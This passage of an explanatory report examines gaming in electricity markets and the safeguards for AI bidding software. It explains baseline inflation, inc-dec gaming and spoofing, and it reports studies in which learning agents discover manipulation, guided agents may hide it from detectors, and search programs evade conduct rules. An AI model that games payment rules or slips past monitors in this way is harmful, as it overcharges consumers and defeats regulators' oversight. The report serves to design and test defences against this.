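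Suppose a household normally uses 0.5 kWh an hour in the afternoon and 1 kWh between 5 pm and 6 pm. During a paid event, it uses 0.4 kWh in that hour and earns £1.35 for saving 0.6 kWh. Before the next event, it runs heaters and a tumble dryer from 2 pm to 5 pm, using an extra 2 kWh each hour. If the adjustment adds the average excess to the baseline, the baseline rises from 1 kWh to 3 kWh.

| | Honest household | Inflated baseline |
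|---|---|---|
| Extra electricity beforehand | 0 kWh | 6 kWh |
| Cost of this at 34p per kWh | £0 | £2.04 |
| Baseline for the paid hour | 1 kWh | 3 kWh |
| Actual use | 0.4 kWh | 0.4 kWh |
| Payment | £1.35 | £5.85 |
| Payment minus extra cost | £1.35 | £3.81 |

The real reduction is 0.6 kWh in both cases, but the trick also adds demand in the three hours before the peak. Each kWh added to the baseline costs three times the retail price, or £1.02, so the trick is profitable when the payment per kWh exceeds that.

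Utility Week found customers on internet forums who claimed to have deliberately increased their use before events. One Reddit user claimed to have spent £45 on electricity and received £220 in a single session. At Octopus's test rate, earning £220 would require cutting use by about 98 kWh. An ordinary British home can draw roughly 23 kW at most, so this person either had an unusual connection, was paid a much higher rate or exaggerated. The operator told Utility Week that it knew of reports of gaming, had alerted suppliers and was reviewing the service.

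The operator, now called the National Energy System Operator (NESO), dropped the same-day adjustment from later rounds. A NESO evaluation gives a reason unrelated to cheating. The adjustment often hid genuine effort, because a household that switched things off early also lowered its own baseline. Ordinary measurement error, by contrast, overstated reductions. Octopus's research centre calculated that the method overestimated its customers' reductions by 13%, according to Utility Week's *Demand reduction measured in last winter’s DFS is ‘too optimistic’*.

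Without the adjustment, a customer can still raise the ten-day average. Using one more kWh at 5 pm on ten weekdays costs £3.40 and adds £2.25 to the payment for one event. The customer loses money if there is only one event, but gains £1.10 if a second event uses the same ten days. A home battery can charge at 5 pm each day and supply the house later, so its owner pays only for the energy lost. If the battery loses 15%, the cost falls from £3.40 to about £0.51. Few people would manage a battery this way by hand, but software that controls thousands of batteries could do it every day.

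Energy UK's *How consumer led flexibility works* (2026) explains that the service now also pays for increases in use. For those events the incentive reverses, and a customer gains by using less on the days that set the baseline.

The forum posts describe people inflating their own baselines, and even those claims are unverified. Learning software could do the same in this service, but there is no documented case. Concern about baselines has still grown in Britain. Grimwood (2026), in *All about that baseline*, reports that an unexpected surge in the cost of letting virtual power plants (groups of small devices that one company controls) trade flexibility led to action to close some loopholes. He adds that whether these plants deliver much flexibility at all is now in question. An independent review by Yu (2025), *AI deployment in electricity networks*, makes recommendations in four areas,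 one of which is tangible benefits for consumers from AI-driven flexibility. The UK government published the review's report in September 2026.

### Rules on conduct

Some gaps don't come from a formula that regulators could fix, so regulators forbid the conduct instead. Australia's ban on false or misleading offers is meant to stop owners from withdrawing cheap energy when rivals have no time to respond. Since 2016, an owner who rebids within about 15 minutes of the delivery period has also had to record at the time what changed, when it changed and when the owner learned of it.

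The record helps an investigator who already has a suspicion, but it is less useful for finding suspicious rebids among some 200,000 a day. Bidding software also receives a new forecast every five minutes, so it can attach a true reason to nearly any rebid, including one it would have made anyway.

PJM uses a blunter rule and locks real-time offer prices 65 minutes before delivery. This stops owners from withdrawing cheap offers at the last moment, but it also stops honest owners from reacting to news. In the earlier example, a coal unit failed at 5.40 pm and a battery owner raised the price for 6 pm to save energy for 7 pm. Under PJM's lock, the owner would have had to set the 6 pm price by 4.55 pm, before the coal unit failed, and the battery might have been empty when the shortage arrived. Levitt and colleagues argue that the lock can interfere with competitive battery offers in this way.

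Failure to deliver reserve is hard to detect because the operator rarely needs most of the reserve it buys. Suppose an owner receives $10 per MW for each hour of reserve and the operator calls on it once in 1,000 hours. An owner who cannot deliver earns $10,000 per MW between calls, so the charge for non-delivery has to exceed $10,000 per MW to remove the profit. Failing to deliver can be more profitable if the charge is below that amount, or below the cost of responding, as it was for Terra-Gen. The operator can also test plants without warning, which makes calls more frequent, so a smaller charge is enough to remove the profit.

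The operator of the Hornsdale Power Reserve, the first large battery in South Australia, paid a penalty of A$900,000 in 2022 for offering reserve that it could not supply. For several months in 2019, it was paid to respond to sudden changes in frequency while the battery was unable to respond as offered. The problem emerged after a large coal unit in Queensland tripped that October and the battery delivered less than expected. The Australian Energy Regulator needed to show only that the battery could not do what its operator had offered. It did not have to prove manipulation, which the case did not involve, and this makes the rule well suited to automated bidders.

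Bids behind a network constraint need a different rule. When power lines out of Scotland are full, the British system operator must pay some plants there to reduce output, and few plants may be in the right place. A licence condition therefore forbids generators from obtaining an "excessive benefit" from such a constraint. In 2023 SSE's generation company agreed to pay £9.78 million over the prices it had charged to reduce output at Foyers, a pumped-storage plant on Loch Ness. That year Ofgem, the British energy regulator, added a second condition for slow-starting plants, because some owners had been declaring that their plants would be off in the evening, then asking very high prices to keep them running.

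These conditions cover any strategy that produces excessive profit. But they don't define "excessive" with a number, so a programmer cannot code it as an exact limit, as one could with New England's $100.

Australia has a related gap that no conduct rule closes. Plants there receive a regional price even if the line connecting them to the rest of the grid is full. Suppose two 100 MW plants, costing $20 and $60 per MWh to run, share a line with room for 100 MW, and the regional price is $80. Each owner wants its plant to run, so both offer at the market's floor price of −$1,000. The operator splits the line equally between them, which costs $2,000 an hour more than running the cheaper plant alone. The offers are not misleading, because the owners intend to honour them.

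### Gaps between two prices

European traders pay an imbalance price when delivery differs from their final position, which should make a deliberate mismatch unprofitable. *Assessing distorted trading incentives of balance responsible parties* (2015), by Scherer, Haubensak and Staake, examines how the Swiss version failed. Two of the three worked for the Swiss system operator.

Until late 2012, a trader who was short of energy when the whole Swiss system was short normally paid 1.56 times (1.2 × 1.3) the Swiss day-ahead price, so being short cost more than buying the energy in Switzerland. But if the Swiss price was €50 per MWh and the German price for the same hour was €100, a trader could sell in Germany without owning any energy, pay the Swiss imbalance price of €78 and keep €22 per MWh, as long as the cross-border lines had room. Traders could often estimate the imbalance price the evening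 before, because it depended mainly on a published day-ahead price.

The opposite case caused an incident in 2012. One night Germany had so much power that its price was strongly negative, while the Swiss day-ahead price was close to zero. Several traders without plants or customers held unsold energy. They would have had to pay someone to take it in Germany, but the Swiss imbalance price stayed positive, so they profited by leaving it unsold. For eight hours this left up to 700 MW of unwanted power on the Swiss grid. Ordinary forecast errors raised the surplus to about 1 GW, more than the reserves available to the system operator.

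The rules already told traders not to create imbalances on purpose. Scherer and colleagues point out that this rule is hard to enforce against a company with customers or wind farms, because a deliberate imbalance looks like a forecasting error. Only pure traders are easy to catch, since their purchases and sales should always cancel out. A more reliable fix is to let the imbalance price follow conditions in neighbouring markets, including negative prices, so that leaving an imbalance costs more than trading it away.

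The same reasoning applies to inc-dec gaming, which exploits the gap between zonal and redispatch prices. Pozzi and colleagues describe several repairs, including nodal pricing, which American markets use to set a separate price at each point of the grid. Under nodal pricing, the gas plant from the earlier example would face a price of €30 in the first market and would not sell, because its running cost is €60. Nodal pricing removes the gap between the two prices, but a plant with few local competitors still has market power, which is one reason New York limits offers in congested areas.

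Europe has chosen to keep zones, so researchers have looked for changes to redispatch. One proposal is to pay plants a zonal price for redispatch instead of their own bids. Pozzi and colleagues review an earlier study that found this more efficient in models with 6 and 24 nodes. They propose letting consumers take part in redispatch by shifting their electricity use to other hours, which would give the operator alternatives to the gaming plant. Consumers are already allowed to do so in seven European countries, including France and the Netherlands.

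The model assumes that consumers offer flexible demand at its true cost and never bid strategically. Real consumers could use the same strategy as the gas plant, by scheduling consumption they don't need and then being paid to cancel it. Adding flexible demand to redispatch would therefore also introduce the baseline problem.

### Narrow rules and broad prohibitions

New England's $100 limit and California's payment formulas are narrow rules. A firm can check its software against them before trading, the operator can apply them within minutes, and nobody has to prove intent. Their exact wording makes them predictable, but bidders can also see what they don't cover. JPMorgan's traders kept finding payments that the latest change did not cover, and German reserve suppliers moved their profit to another price within months.

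A broad prohibition, such as FERC's ban on manipulation or the British ban on excessive benefit, has no exact threshold. It covers strategies that its drafters never imagined, which is its main advantage against software that searches for profitable strategies. But firms learn what it means only from later cases, which can take years. Powhatan's dispute with FERC lasted more than a decade without a trial on whether its trades were fraudulent.

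Uncertainty can also deter trades that help consumers. Suppose a battery owner could earn $2,000 by rebidding when a plant fails, and the rebid would save buyers $20,000. If the owner sees a 1% chance that a regulator will mistake the rebid for manipulation and impose costs of $500,000, the expected cost of $5,000 exceeds the gain, so the owner does not rebid. AEMC staff had a similar concern when they rejected a general ban on algorithms. There are no good estimates of how many useful trades broad rules prevent, and firms facing investigation have an incentive to exaggerate the number.

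Formula repairs and general prohibitions work best on different problems. If a strategy depends on a flaw in a formula, repairing the formula stops every bidder at once, honest or not, and the regulator doesn't have to judge motives. A general prohibition is better kept for deception and for the period before a repair takes effect. Under a prohibition alone, firms have to turn down money they could still earn through the flawed formula, and learning software will keep finding that money unless someone intervenes.

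### Less time to respond

A narrow rule protects consumers only until somebody finds a way around it. Suppose bidders need S weeks to find a new gap and the rule-maker needs R weeks to notice and close it. If this keeps repeating, some gap is open for a share of the time equal to

R / (R + S)

If finding a gap in the rules and closing it each take 26 weeks, a gap is open half the time. If software cuts the search to one week and the rule-maker is no faster, the share rises to 96%. To bring it back to half, the rule-maker would also have to respond within a week, which no process with consultation and legal approval can do.

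The simulated bidder that learned inc-dec gaming on a six-node grid needed about 2,000 market sessions. An hourly market takes 83 days to run that many sessions, and Australia's five-minute market takes seven, so one week is not an absurd estimate. Learning would probably take longer on a real grid, which is much noisier, and the simulated bidder's designers knew where to look.

Rule-makers publish draft rules months before a market opens, and a firm can program a draft into a simulator and train its bidding software on it. By the first day of trading, the software could already have found the rules' weak points, at least those that the simulator reproduces.

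Rule-makers can do the same before they adopt the rule. Poplavskaya and colleagues in effect did this for the European balancing reform, and their simulation predicted higher bids in the capacity market. A simulation will miss some gaps, but rule-makers can fix the ones it reveals without a penalty case or a refund. In a call for evidence, the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) asks whether market rules will stay robust when AI systems coordinate activity at greater speed and scale. Responses are due by 6 November 2026.

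A daily cap on what each plant can receive under a payment formula would limit losses while a gap in the formula is being fixed. A gap worth $50,000 a day that takes 26 weeks to close would cost $9.1 million without a cap and $1.8 million with a cap of $10,000 a day. The cap would also limit payments to honest plants that run at a heavy loss during an emergency, so the operator would need a way to pay them the rest after checking their costs.

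## What safeguards can be built in before a bidder trades?

An asset operator can act sooner than a rule-maker because it decides, before the first bid, what its software can do. A design-stage safeguard is a limit, test or training choice that developers build into a bidder before it trades. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety, financial regulators already require trading firms to have risk limits before each trade, a switch that stops the software, surveillance for manipulative patterns and thorough records.

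### A written list

The first safeguard is a document that lists the products the software may trade and the trading patterns it must avoid. Kurz and Stricker recommend checking permission to trade in two steps, because a European firm needs both legal authority to trade electricity and admission to each exchange. A firm registered with its regulator may still not be a member of the exchange with the best price.

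Some forbidden patterns are easier to code than others. A ban on selling reserve that a battery cannot deliver takes only arithmetic. Supplying 50 MW for an hour takes 50 MWh of stored energy, so a battery with 30 MWh left can offer at most 30 MW for that hour. A ban on trades that cancel each other out is harder because it needs a definition of "cancel". A ban on offers that the owner plans to withdraw is harder still, because a learning bidder's strategy is a table or network of numbers, and nobody can read a plan to withdraw from those numbers.

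The list gives developers something to code and test, but it covers only strategies already known from earlier cases. Listing all twelve strategies in JPMorgan's settlement, for example, would not cover a thirteenth. Kurz and Stricker also warn that any fixed encoding of the law goes out of date, so the firm has to keep revising it.

### Limits on what the software can do

Developers next decide which actions the software can take. If only staff can report an outage or take a battery out of service, the software cannot learn Terra-Gen's strategy, however profitable it would be. This is the most dependable safeguard because training cannot make the software take an action that is unavailable to it.

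Limits on price are less clear-cut. In ASSUME, an open-source simulator of electricity markets, the learning network produces a number between −1 and 1, and the program multiplies it by a maximum price to get the bid. In the simulator's tutorial, a large plant that costs €55.70 per MWh to run learns to bid just below €85.70, the cost of the next most expensive plant. With a maximum of €70, it could bid at most €14.30 above its cost instead of nearly €30.

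In the inc-dec example, a ban on offers below the gas plant's €60 running cost would prevent its €49 gaming bid. But it would also block some honest bids. Suppose the price will be €50 for three hours and restarting the plant after a shutdown costs €10,000. Running at 100 MW through those hours loses only €3,000, so the owner has a good reason to offer €49. The ban also wouldn't stop plants on the other side of the line from gaming redispatch by offering too high.

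Most experiments with limits on battery bidders concern the battery's physical safety. *A Learning-based Optimal Market Bidding Strategy for Price-Maker Energy Storage* (Badoual and Moura, 2021) used a conventional optimiser to supervise an actor-critic learner. The optimiser chose the bids for the first 400 steps, and the learner's share then rose to half. A penalty in the reward discouraged bids that would overcharge or overdrain the battery, and a shield blocked any that remained. In a simulation using five months of Australian demand data from 2018, the combination earned $599 a day, while the optimiser alone earned $175. Even with the penalty, the shield had to block 6% of the learner's bids.

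The learner earned more because it adapted to its own effect on the price, not because of the safeguards. The researchers had made the battery unrealistically large, at about 1,000 MWh, so that its bids would move the price. The optimiser did not account for this effect and sold only 15% of the capacity it offered, while the learner sold 80%. The shield protected the battery, but nothing in the design limited the battery's market power.

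*Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection* (Chen, Kuo and Ou, 2026) tests a more recent method on New York prices with a 10 MWh battery. The software chooses among 21 levels of charging and discharging. Before each choice, an action mask sets the probability of every infeasible level to zero. A second layer, called projection, corrects any infeasible choice that still gets through. The table shows results for April to June 2020, when the pandemic had reduced within-day price differences to 28% of their level in the training data.

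| | Profit per two weeks | Infeasible requests | Violations of the limit on sudden power changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and projection | $18.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection only | $17.28 | 2,259 | 0 |
| Neither | $14.31 | 2,257 | 23 |

Profit was slightly higher with the limits than without them. But the researchers switched the limits off only after training, so the figures do not show what software trained without them would have earned. A conventional optimiser with the same forecasts made $22.94, although the gap was smaller than the variation between training runs.

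Correcting bids after the software has chosen them can also interfere with learning. Many markets require a bid to list its prices in rising order, so some developers sort the prices before submission. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids* (2026) explains that training then credits the unsorted bid with the sorted bid's results. *Reinforcement Learning Based Bidding Framework with High-dimensional Bids in Power Markets* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) avoids this mismatch by having the neural network describe a whole supply curve, from which a bid in the required format is extracted.

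### A changed training objective

Gaming often consists of bids that are each permitted. A limit on single bids then misses it, and software that pursues profit alone may well find it. In a simulated financial market, *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) found that a learning agent could recover profitable manipulation without a model of the market. Developers can respond by changing what they reward:

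maximise E[profit] subject to E[V] ≤ d

E means the expected value, V measures violations and d is the amount the developer tolerates. Software cannot learn directly from a condition of this kind, so developers turn it into a penalty with a multiplier, λ:

maximise E[profit] − λ(E[V] − d)

After each round of training, they update the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(V − d))

Here β is a step size. The penalty rises while violations exceed d and falls when they drop below it. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), a study of learning under shared limits, uses this kind of update.

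On a windy day with an 80% chance of redispatch, the gas plant's €49 bid earns €14 per MWh on average and the honest bid earns nothing, so the expected penalty must exceed €14 per MWh to deter gaming. Suppose V is 1 on a day when the software games and 0 otherwise, d is 0.1, β is 2, and the software always picks the more profitable bid. Each day of gaming raises λ by 1.8. After eight such days, λ reaches 14.4 and the software switches to the honest bid. Each honest day then lowers λ by 0.2, so gaming is profitable again after three days. In the long run, the software games on one windy day in ten, the limit set by d.

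Setting d to zero is risky because detectors make mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of honest days, V stays above zero on average whatever the software does, and λ keeps rising. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of software that controls buildings, reports a similar problem. Some simulations started at uncomfortable temperatures, so the software could not avoid every violation. The multiplier climbed to its ceiling of 100 in all ten training runs, and the buildings used more energy as a result. The standard theory assumes that at least one strategy meets every limit with room to spare.

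The limit also applies only on average. If one day in ten is windy and d is 10% of all days, a plant can game on every windy day and still comply.

A detector that catches only half the cases raises the required penalty from €14 to €28 per flagged case. It also weakens the limit, because a flagged violation rate of 10% now corresponds to an actual rate of 20%. A higher penalty can make up for random misses, but not for a recognisable variant that the detector misses. If it flags offers of €49 or less, for example, an offer of €49.50 still sells at the €50 clearing price and earns the same €14 without incurring the penalty.

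Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested this kind of guidance in a simulated stock market with about 1,000 other traders. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, often to create a false impression of demand. Byrd programmed a trader to spoof, trained a detector on its orders, and then trained new trading software with Q-learning. When the reward was profit minus transaction costs, the software learned to spoof on its own. Byrd compared this software with versions that received one of two forms of guidance from the detector, whose score runs from 0 to 1, and with a version that could not place the orders needed for spoofing.

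| Training method | Average profit per day | Average detector score |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Detector score reduces the reward | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Detector score makes suspicious actions less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 |
| No spoofing orders available | $405 | 0 |

Guidance reduced profit by about two thirds, and removing the actions reduced it by over 99%. Byrd concludes that the guided software earned good profits without learning to spoof, but it may have kept part of the manipulation in a form that the detector did not recognise. High-frequency traders, the group that spoofing harmed, lost about $85,000 a day on average against the guided software and less than $2,000 against the restricted version. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises.

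A developer could discourage inc-dec gaming without a detector by calculating the reward as if the plant had to deliver every day-ahead sale. The €49 bid would then lose €10 whenever it sold, so the software would not be rewarded for making it. But the software also wouldn't learn to offer useful redispatch. In a related warning, ASSUME's developers say that agents whose reward spells out the preferred behaviour often perform poorly outside the scenario their designers had in mind.

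### Adversarial tests in a simulator

Developers can look for exploits by training the bidder in two versions of the same simulated market, one with a suspected gap and one without. In the redispatch example, they would set the buyback price at €30 in one version and at €50, the zonal price, in the other. At €50, the gaming bid earns nothing when the operator redispatches the plant and loses €10 when it doesn't. An honest bidder offers €60 in both versions, so if the offer drops to €49 only when the gap is present, the software has learned to exploit it.

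Comparing a bidder with reference bids can help developers spot possible use of market power. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks, includes a market with five competing generating companies. It provides one set of bids at cost, one at the maximum markup and one halfway between. Developers can see where a learned strategy falls on that scale, although there may be a legitimate reason for a high bid that the simulator leaves out.

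A more demanding test trains a second program to earn money without triggering the safeguards. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) did this in a simulated stock market. Their search programs evaded the conduct rules by splitting a large order into smaller ones. The researchers also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to look for evasive strategies, and it refused in all 240 rounds. A firm that relied on such a model for its adversarial tests could mistake the refusals for evidence that the safeguards work.

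A clean test result proves little. If the bidder commits no violations in 300 independent tests, its true violation rate could still be about 1%, because a bidder with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. In Australia's five-minute market, a 1% rate would mean violations in roughly 1,050 intervals a year. The test bidder may also have got stuck before it found a profitable strategy, as some simulated redispatch bidders did.

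A simulator can leave out some exploits and give wrong results for others. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* reports that errors in estimating how trades move prices can severely undermine manipulation. A simulator with the wrong price response could therefore make a manipulative strategy look unprofitable when it would work in the real market.

### Back-tests on past data

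In a back-test, developers replay past market data and calculate what the bidder would have earned. This catches faulty bids, strategies that lose money and poor performance in unusual periods. For example, Chen and colleagues tested software on the spring of 2020, when price differences were much smaller than those it had trained on. Developers can also count how often the forbidden patterns from the written list appear.

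Liu and colleagues trained a battery bidder on older prices from the PJM electricity market and tested it on more recent ones. It earned 15.4% more than learning software that used simpler bids. But the test used recorded prices, which did not change in response to what the battery did. That is a reasonable approximation for a small battery, but a poor one for a battery large enough to move prices.

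In the market with the wind farm, coal plant and gas plant, the recorded price is $140 when demand is 780 MW. If a developer back-tests a 100 MW battery that offers at $50, replaying the recorded prices gives revenue of $14,000 for the hour. But the battery would displace the gas plant, so the coal plant would set the price at $60 and the revenue would be $6,000. The developer would get the correct figure by replaying the old bids through the clearing rules with the battery's offer added.

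Replaying the bids still assumes that rivals would have made the same ones with the battery in the market. After the battery arrives, the coal owner could respond with the $300 offer from the earlier example, which would bring the price back to $140. The old data don't show this response because the coal owner had no reason to make it before. Badoual and Moura's result has the same weakness because every rival in their simulation bid a fixed quantity at a fixed price.

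Rivals cannot react to the software's bids in a back-test, so back-tests are better at finding faults in the software than at predicting its effect on other bidders. Rivals can react in a simulator or in the real market, but in a simulator they react as its developers have programmed or trained them to.

### A separate check before each bid

The last safeguard is a separate program that inspects bids and blocks any that break a rule. Kurz and Stricker propose treating AI as a bounded component whose bids must pass such a check. The check releases a bid only if the market is still open for that period, the firm has access to the market and may trade the product, and the bid satisfies every encoded regulation and stays within a risk budget.

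Kurz and Stricker's design switches from the learned strategy to a conservative one if market conditions drift too far from those in training, or if the software's estimates of its own uncertainty prove unreliable. The system records the inputs, forecast, bid, check result and active strategy for every decision. Before release, the firm would test the software under congestion, forecast shocks, plant outages and a breakdown of the link between national markets. Kurz and Stricker have not yet tested the design on market data.

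Sending nothing is not always safe in electricity markets. If a check had blocked the Australian battery owner's rebid after the coal unit failed, the old $100 offer would have stood and the battery would have discharged too early. A pivotal plant that sends no bid withholds capacity from the market. These sellers need a safe fallback bid, which someone must define beforehand.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a proposal for financial trading, rejects the use of a second language model as a filter because it might miss one bad trade in a thousand. It proposes releasing an order only after a program has proved mathematically that the order is within the limits. The proof covers only limits that somebody has written down. If 1% of an average Australian unit's 189,000 bids a year broke those limits, a language model that missed one in a thousand would let through about two, and a correct proof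 system would let through none.

Powhatan's trades show how narrow such a limit can be. A check could easily block two opposite trades between the same two places, but a trader could get around it by trading from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Those three price bets also cancel out, so the trader could still collect the rebate without price risk. A broader check would compare total trading volume with net price risk and block large volumes that carry almost no risk.

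Pre-trade safeguards can also miss harm that takes several steps to appear. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a shield that simulates the grid one step ahead and rejects any action that would overload a line. Simulating one step can be enough to foresee an overload, but inc-dec gaming becomes visible only when the plant buys back its energy in the next market.

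Checks can also block useful trades. In Nandi and colleagues' stock-market simulation, the fuller set of checks reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%. Without checks, the model's only violations were orders that would have traded against its own orders. The checks stopped all of these violations, but such orders made up 16 of the 89 rejections. Most of the rest broke a limit on how many prices the model could quote at once. A firm that records the reason for each rejection can find limits that block trades without preventing harm. *ReguSim* (2026), a test of language-model traders, separates breaches of market rules from orders that fail for practical reasons such as a lack of cash.

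The records also show what the software would do without the check. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the projection layer corrected over 2,000 infeasible requests, while the executed actions looked flawless. If a check blocks that many bids, an error in it could let them all through.

### The purpose of a rule

Every safeguard against gaming needs a definition of gaming, but "do not defeat the purpose of the rule" has no agreed formula. Byrd says there are examples of spoofing but "no programmable definition".

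A developer could try to code the two questions from the discussion of ethics as tests: whether a bid makes sense without the extra payment, and whether the seller provides what the payment is for. The first test can be calculated. Without redispatch, the gas plant's €49 bid loses €10 per MWh, so it fails. If the plant would otherwise face a €10,000 restart, the same bid saves the owner €7,000 over three hours and passes. The calculation can distinguish identical bids made for different purposes, but it relies on the owner's estimate of the restart cost.

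The second question requires a different definition for every product. A battery paid for reserve has to respond when called, while a plant paid for redispatch has to relieve an overload that would have existed without its own bid. To check for such an overload, a developer would have to simulate the grid without that bid, using network data and rivals' bids that only the system operator normally has. People may also disagree about what a payment is for, and a developer cannot resolve that disagreement in code. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector* (Pelekis, Karakolis and colleagues, 2024) suggests that ethical principles can guide firms where technology enables practices that lawmakers did not anticipate. But the principles it reviews, such as fairness and the prevention of harm, are too general to turn into a limit on bids.

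Developers could instead train a detector to find the pattern that past enforcement cases share. The main obstacle is the small number of examples. Byrd's simulation produced 84,666 labelled sequences of spoofing, whereas the US regulator of futures markets filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020. Electricity cases are also hard to label, because some of the best known, such as JPMorgan's and Powhatan's, ended without a trial. Strategies that nobody caught would appear in the training data as honest trading.

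A detector can also do well in tests because the tests are easy. Byrd's detector raised 36 false alarms and missed one case among about 520,000 sequences, but the same hand-written trading program had produced all the spoofing. Nandi and colleagues trained a detector on normal trading instead. It caught all 2,400 evasive sessions they tested but also flagged 15% of sessions by a large, legitimate trader.

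Explanations of individual bids are another way to look for gaming. One method estimates how much each input contributed to the bid. A more direct method changes one input, keeps the others fixed and compares the results. If the gas plant's software offers €60 on a calm day and €49 when the developer changes only the wind forecast, the reason needs investigating, because wind does not affect the plant's fuel cost. This test is less useful for a battery, whose honest bids should respond to wind because wind affects later prices.

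Developers can also test the reason given for a rebid by changing an input. Suppose the software raises its price after a coal unit fails and gives the failure as the reason. The developer can rerun the decision as if the unit were still working. If the software still raises its price, the failure did not cause the rebid. The test requires a complete record of the inputs and the exact version of the software that made the decision. It can show which facts changed a bid, but people still have to decide whether responding to those facts defeats the rule's purpose.

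## Which bidding decisions need a human?

There are too many bids for a person to judge each one against the purpose of a rule. A battery in Australia's National Electricity Market can offer energy and ten frequency services: regulation up and down, and four speeds of emergency response in each direction. Its software could submit 11 offers in each of the day's 288 five-minute intervals, or 3,168 offers a day. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 26.4 hours.

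This is an upper-end illustration, because a battery operator doesn't have to change every offer in every interval. The average generating unit had 189,000 bids in 2025, or about 518 a day, which would take 4.3 hours to review at 30 seconds each. Batteries are closer to the upper end. Their operators submitted 49 million rebids that year, and Eschenbaum counted 52 batteries in roughly the same period, which suggests about 2,600 rebids a day per battery, or 21.5 hours of review. Thirty seconds is also optimistic for an offer that spreads capacity over ten price bands and depends on forecasts and stored energy.

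### Approving, supervising and setting limits

Pelekis and colleagues list three terms for human oversight from European guidelines on AI. Applied roughly to bidding, human-in-the-loop means a person approves each bid before submission, human-on-the-loop means a person watches the AI and can intervene, and human-in-command means a person approves the limits within which the AI acts.

| | Approve each bid | Supervise and intervene | Approve limits in advance |
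|---|---|---|---|
| Market speed | Fast enough for daily or yearly auctions, too slow for five-minute rebids | Fast enough if the harm builds up over hours or days | Works at any speed |
| Information | The bid and the forecast behind it | Alerts, positions and patterns across many bids | Test results, but not the situations still to come |
| Ability to act | Can prevent the bid | Can change only later bids | Can prevent foreseen problems only |

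By the time a supervisor intervenes, a bidding error has already lost money. If a faulty forecast makes a 100 MW battery sell at $20 per MWh when the same energy could earn $300 per MWh that evening, each five-minute interval costs the owner about $2,300. If the alarm takes one minute to sound, and the supervisor takes 15 minutes to understand it and four to send a correction, the owner loses about $9,300 over four intervals.

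In a day-ahead auction, a trader has hours to check the bid, but an error that gets through commits the firm for a whole day. It is therefore realistic for a person to approve bids before submission where they are few and large, but firms have to rely mainly on limits where bids are many and small. All the traders who took part in ACM's study reported having such limits and control procedures, though the regulator did not check whether they worked.

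### The Finnish bid of November 2023

A human trader submitted the bid that disrupted the Finnish electricity market in November 2023, and there is no sign that learning software was involved. On 23 November, the trading company Kinect Energy Sweden sent the Nord Pool exchange an offer in the auction for the next day. Kinect sold an average of 5,787 MW across 24 November, according to Nord Pool's *Regarding market results in Finland for the delivery day 24.11.2023* (2023), while Finland was consuming about 11,000 MW. Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* (2023) put the resulting average price at −€203 per MWh, compared with about €35 for the Nordic region. From 2 pm to midnight the price was −€500, the lowest the auction allowed.

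Kinect had meant to buy electricity that day. The company told the Finnish Energy Authority that a human error had multiplied a wind farm's production forecast by a thousand, according to the broadcaster MTV Uutiset. A stand-in trader who did not know about the error sent the bid. The public version of Kinect's report omits how the error arose, but an industry representative wondered whether somebody had confused kilowatts with megawatts. Multiplying a forecast of about 6 MW by a thousand would be enough to produce a sale of this size.

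Simple comparisons would have exposed the mistake. The firm offered to sell when it needed to buy, and the amount nearly matched the highest combined output of all Finland's wind farms that winter. Finland's government estimated that the offer was on the order of 100 times the normal size. A person approving a bid needs to see these comparisons alongside it, because someone who trusts the forecast has no other reason to doubt the bid.

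The exchange did not stop the bid either. The Finnish delegation complained in *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (Council of the European Union, 2023) that the exchanges had not reacted during bidding or after the results appeared, and had refused to correct an obvious fault. An editor on Montel's energy news podcast, *Plugged In*, recalls asking whether the price was correct and being told it was firm. The Norwegian regulator closed its inquiry in October 2024. It found no breach of Nord Pool's duties under EU market-coupling rules but asked the exchange to keep strengthening its measures (NVE-RME, *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland*, 2024). Finland wants exchanges to have the power and the duty to correct obvious errors.

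The greater danger came after the auction, because generators that had failed to sell could have shut down and left the country short of power for half the day. That evening Fingrid, Finland's system operator, announced in *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices and no price steer* (2023) that the price no longer guided production correctly, and asked traders to resubmit their positions in the intraday market. Producers stayed available and offered power at about €70 to €80 per MWh, and Kinect bought back nearly everything it had sold.

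Selling 138,888 MWh at −€203 per MWh and buying it back at €75 would cost about €39 million. Kinect's reported loss was around €50 million. If producers had charged the intraday maximum of €10,000 per MWh, the buyback alone would have cost nearly €1.4 billion. The system therefore depended on a rapid public appeal and on sellers who did not exploit the error.

In December 2025, the Finnish Energy Authority found that the bid was market manipulation because it had sent false or misleading signals, even though nobody had intended to manipulate the market. Mediafax's *Traderul care a provocat prăbușirea pieței de energie din Finlanda va fi* reports that the authority considered Kinect negligent. According to ERR's *Soome regulaator nõuab energiafirmalt turumanipulatsiooni eest trahvi*, the authority later proposed a penalty of €9.25 million, or 5.5% of the company's 2023 turnover; the maximum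 is 10%. The Market Court must still decide whether to impose it.

In a smaller case under the same EU regulation, Lithuania's energy regulator, NERC (2026), fined the grid operator Litgrid €21,500 for an order that caused a shortage and raised balancing prices. A firm that discovers such an error has to consider disclosing it as well as correcting it. Energy Trading Regulation's *REMIT Fine in Finland* notes an emerging practice of treating an erroneous order as possible inside information until the firm discloses it.

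### Decisions that justify a person's time

A review is worthwhile when

p × c × H > cost of the review and any delay

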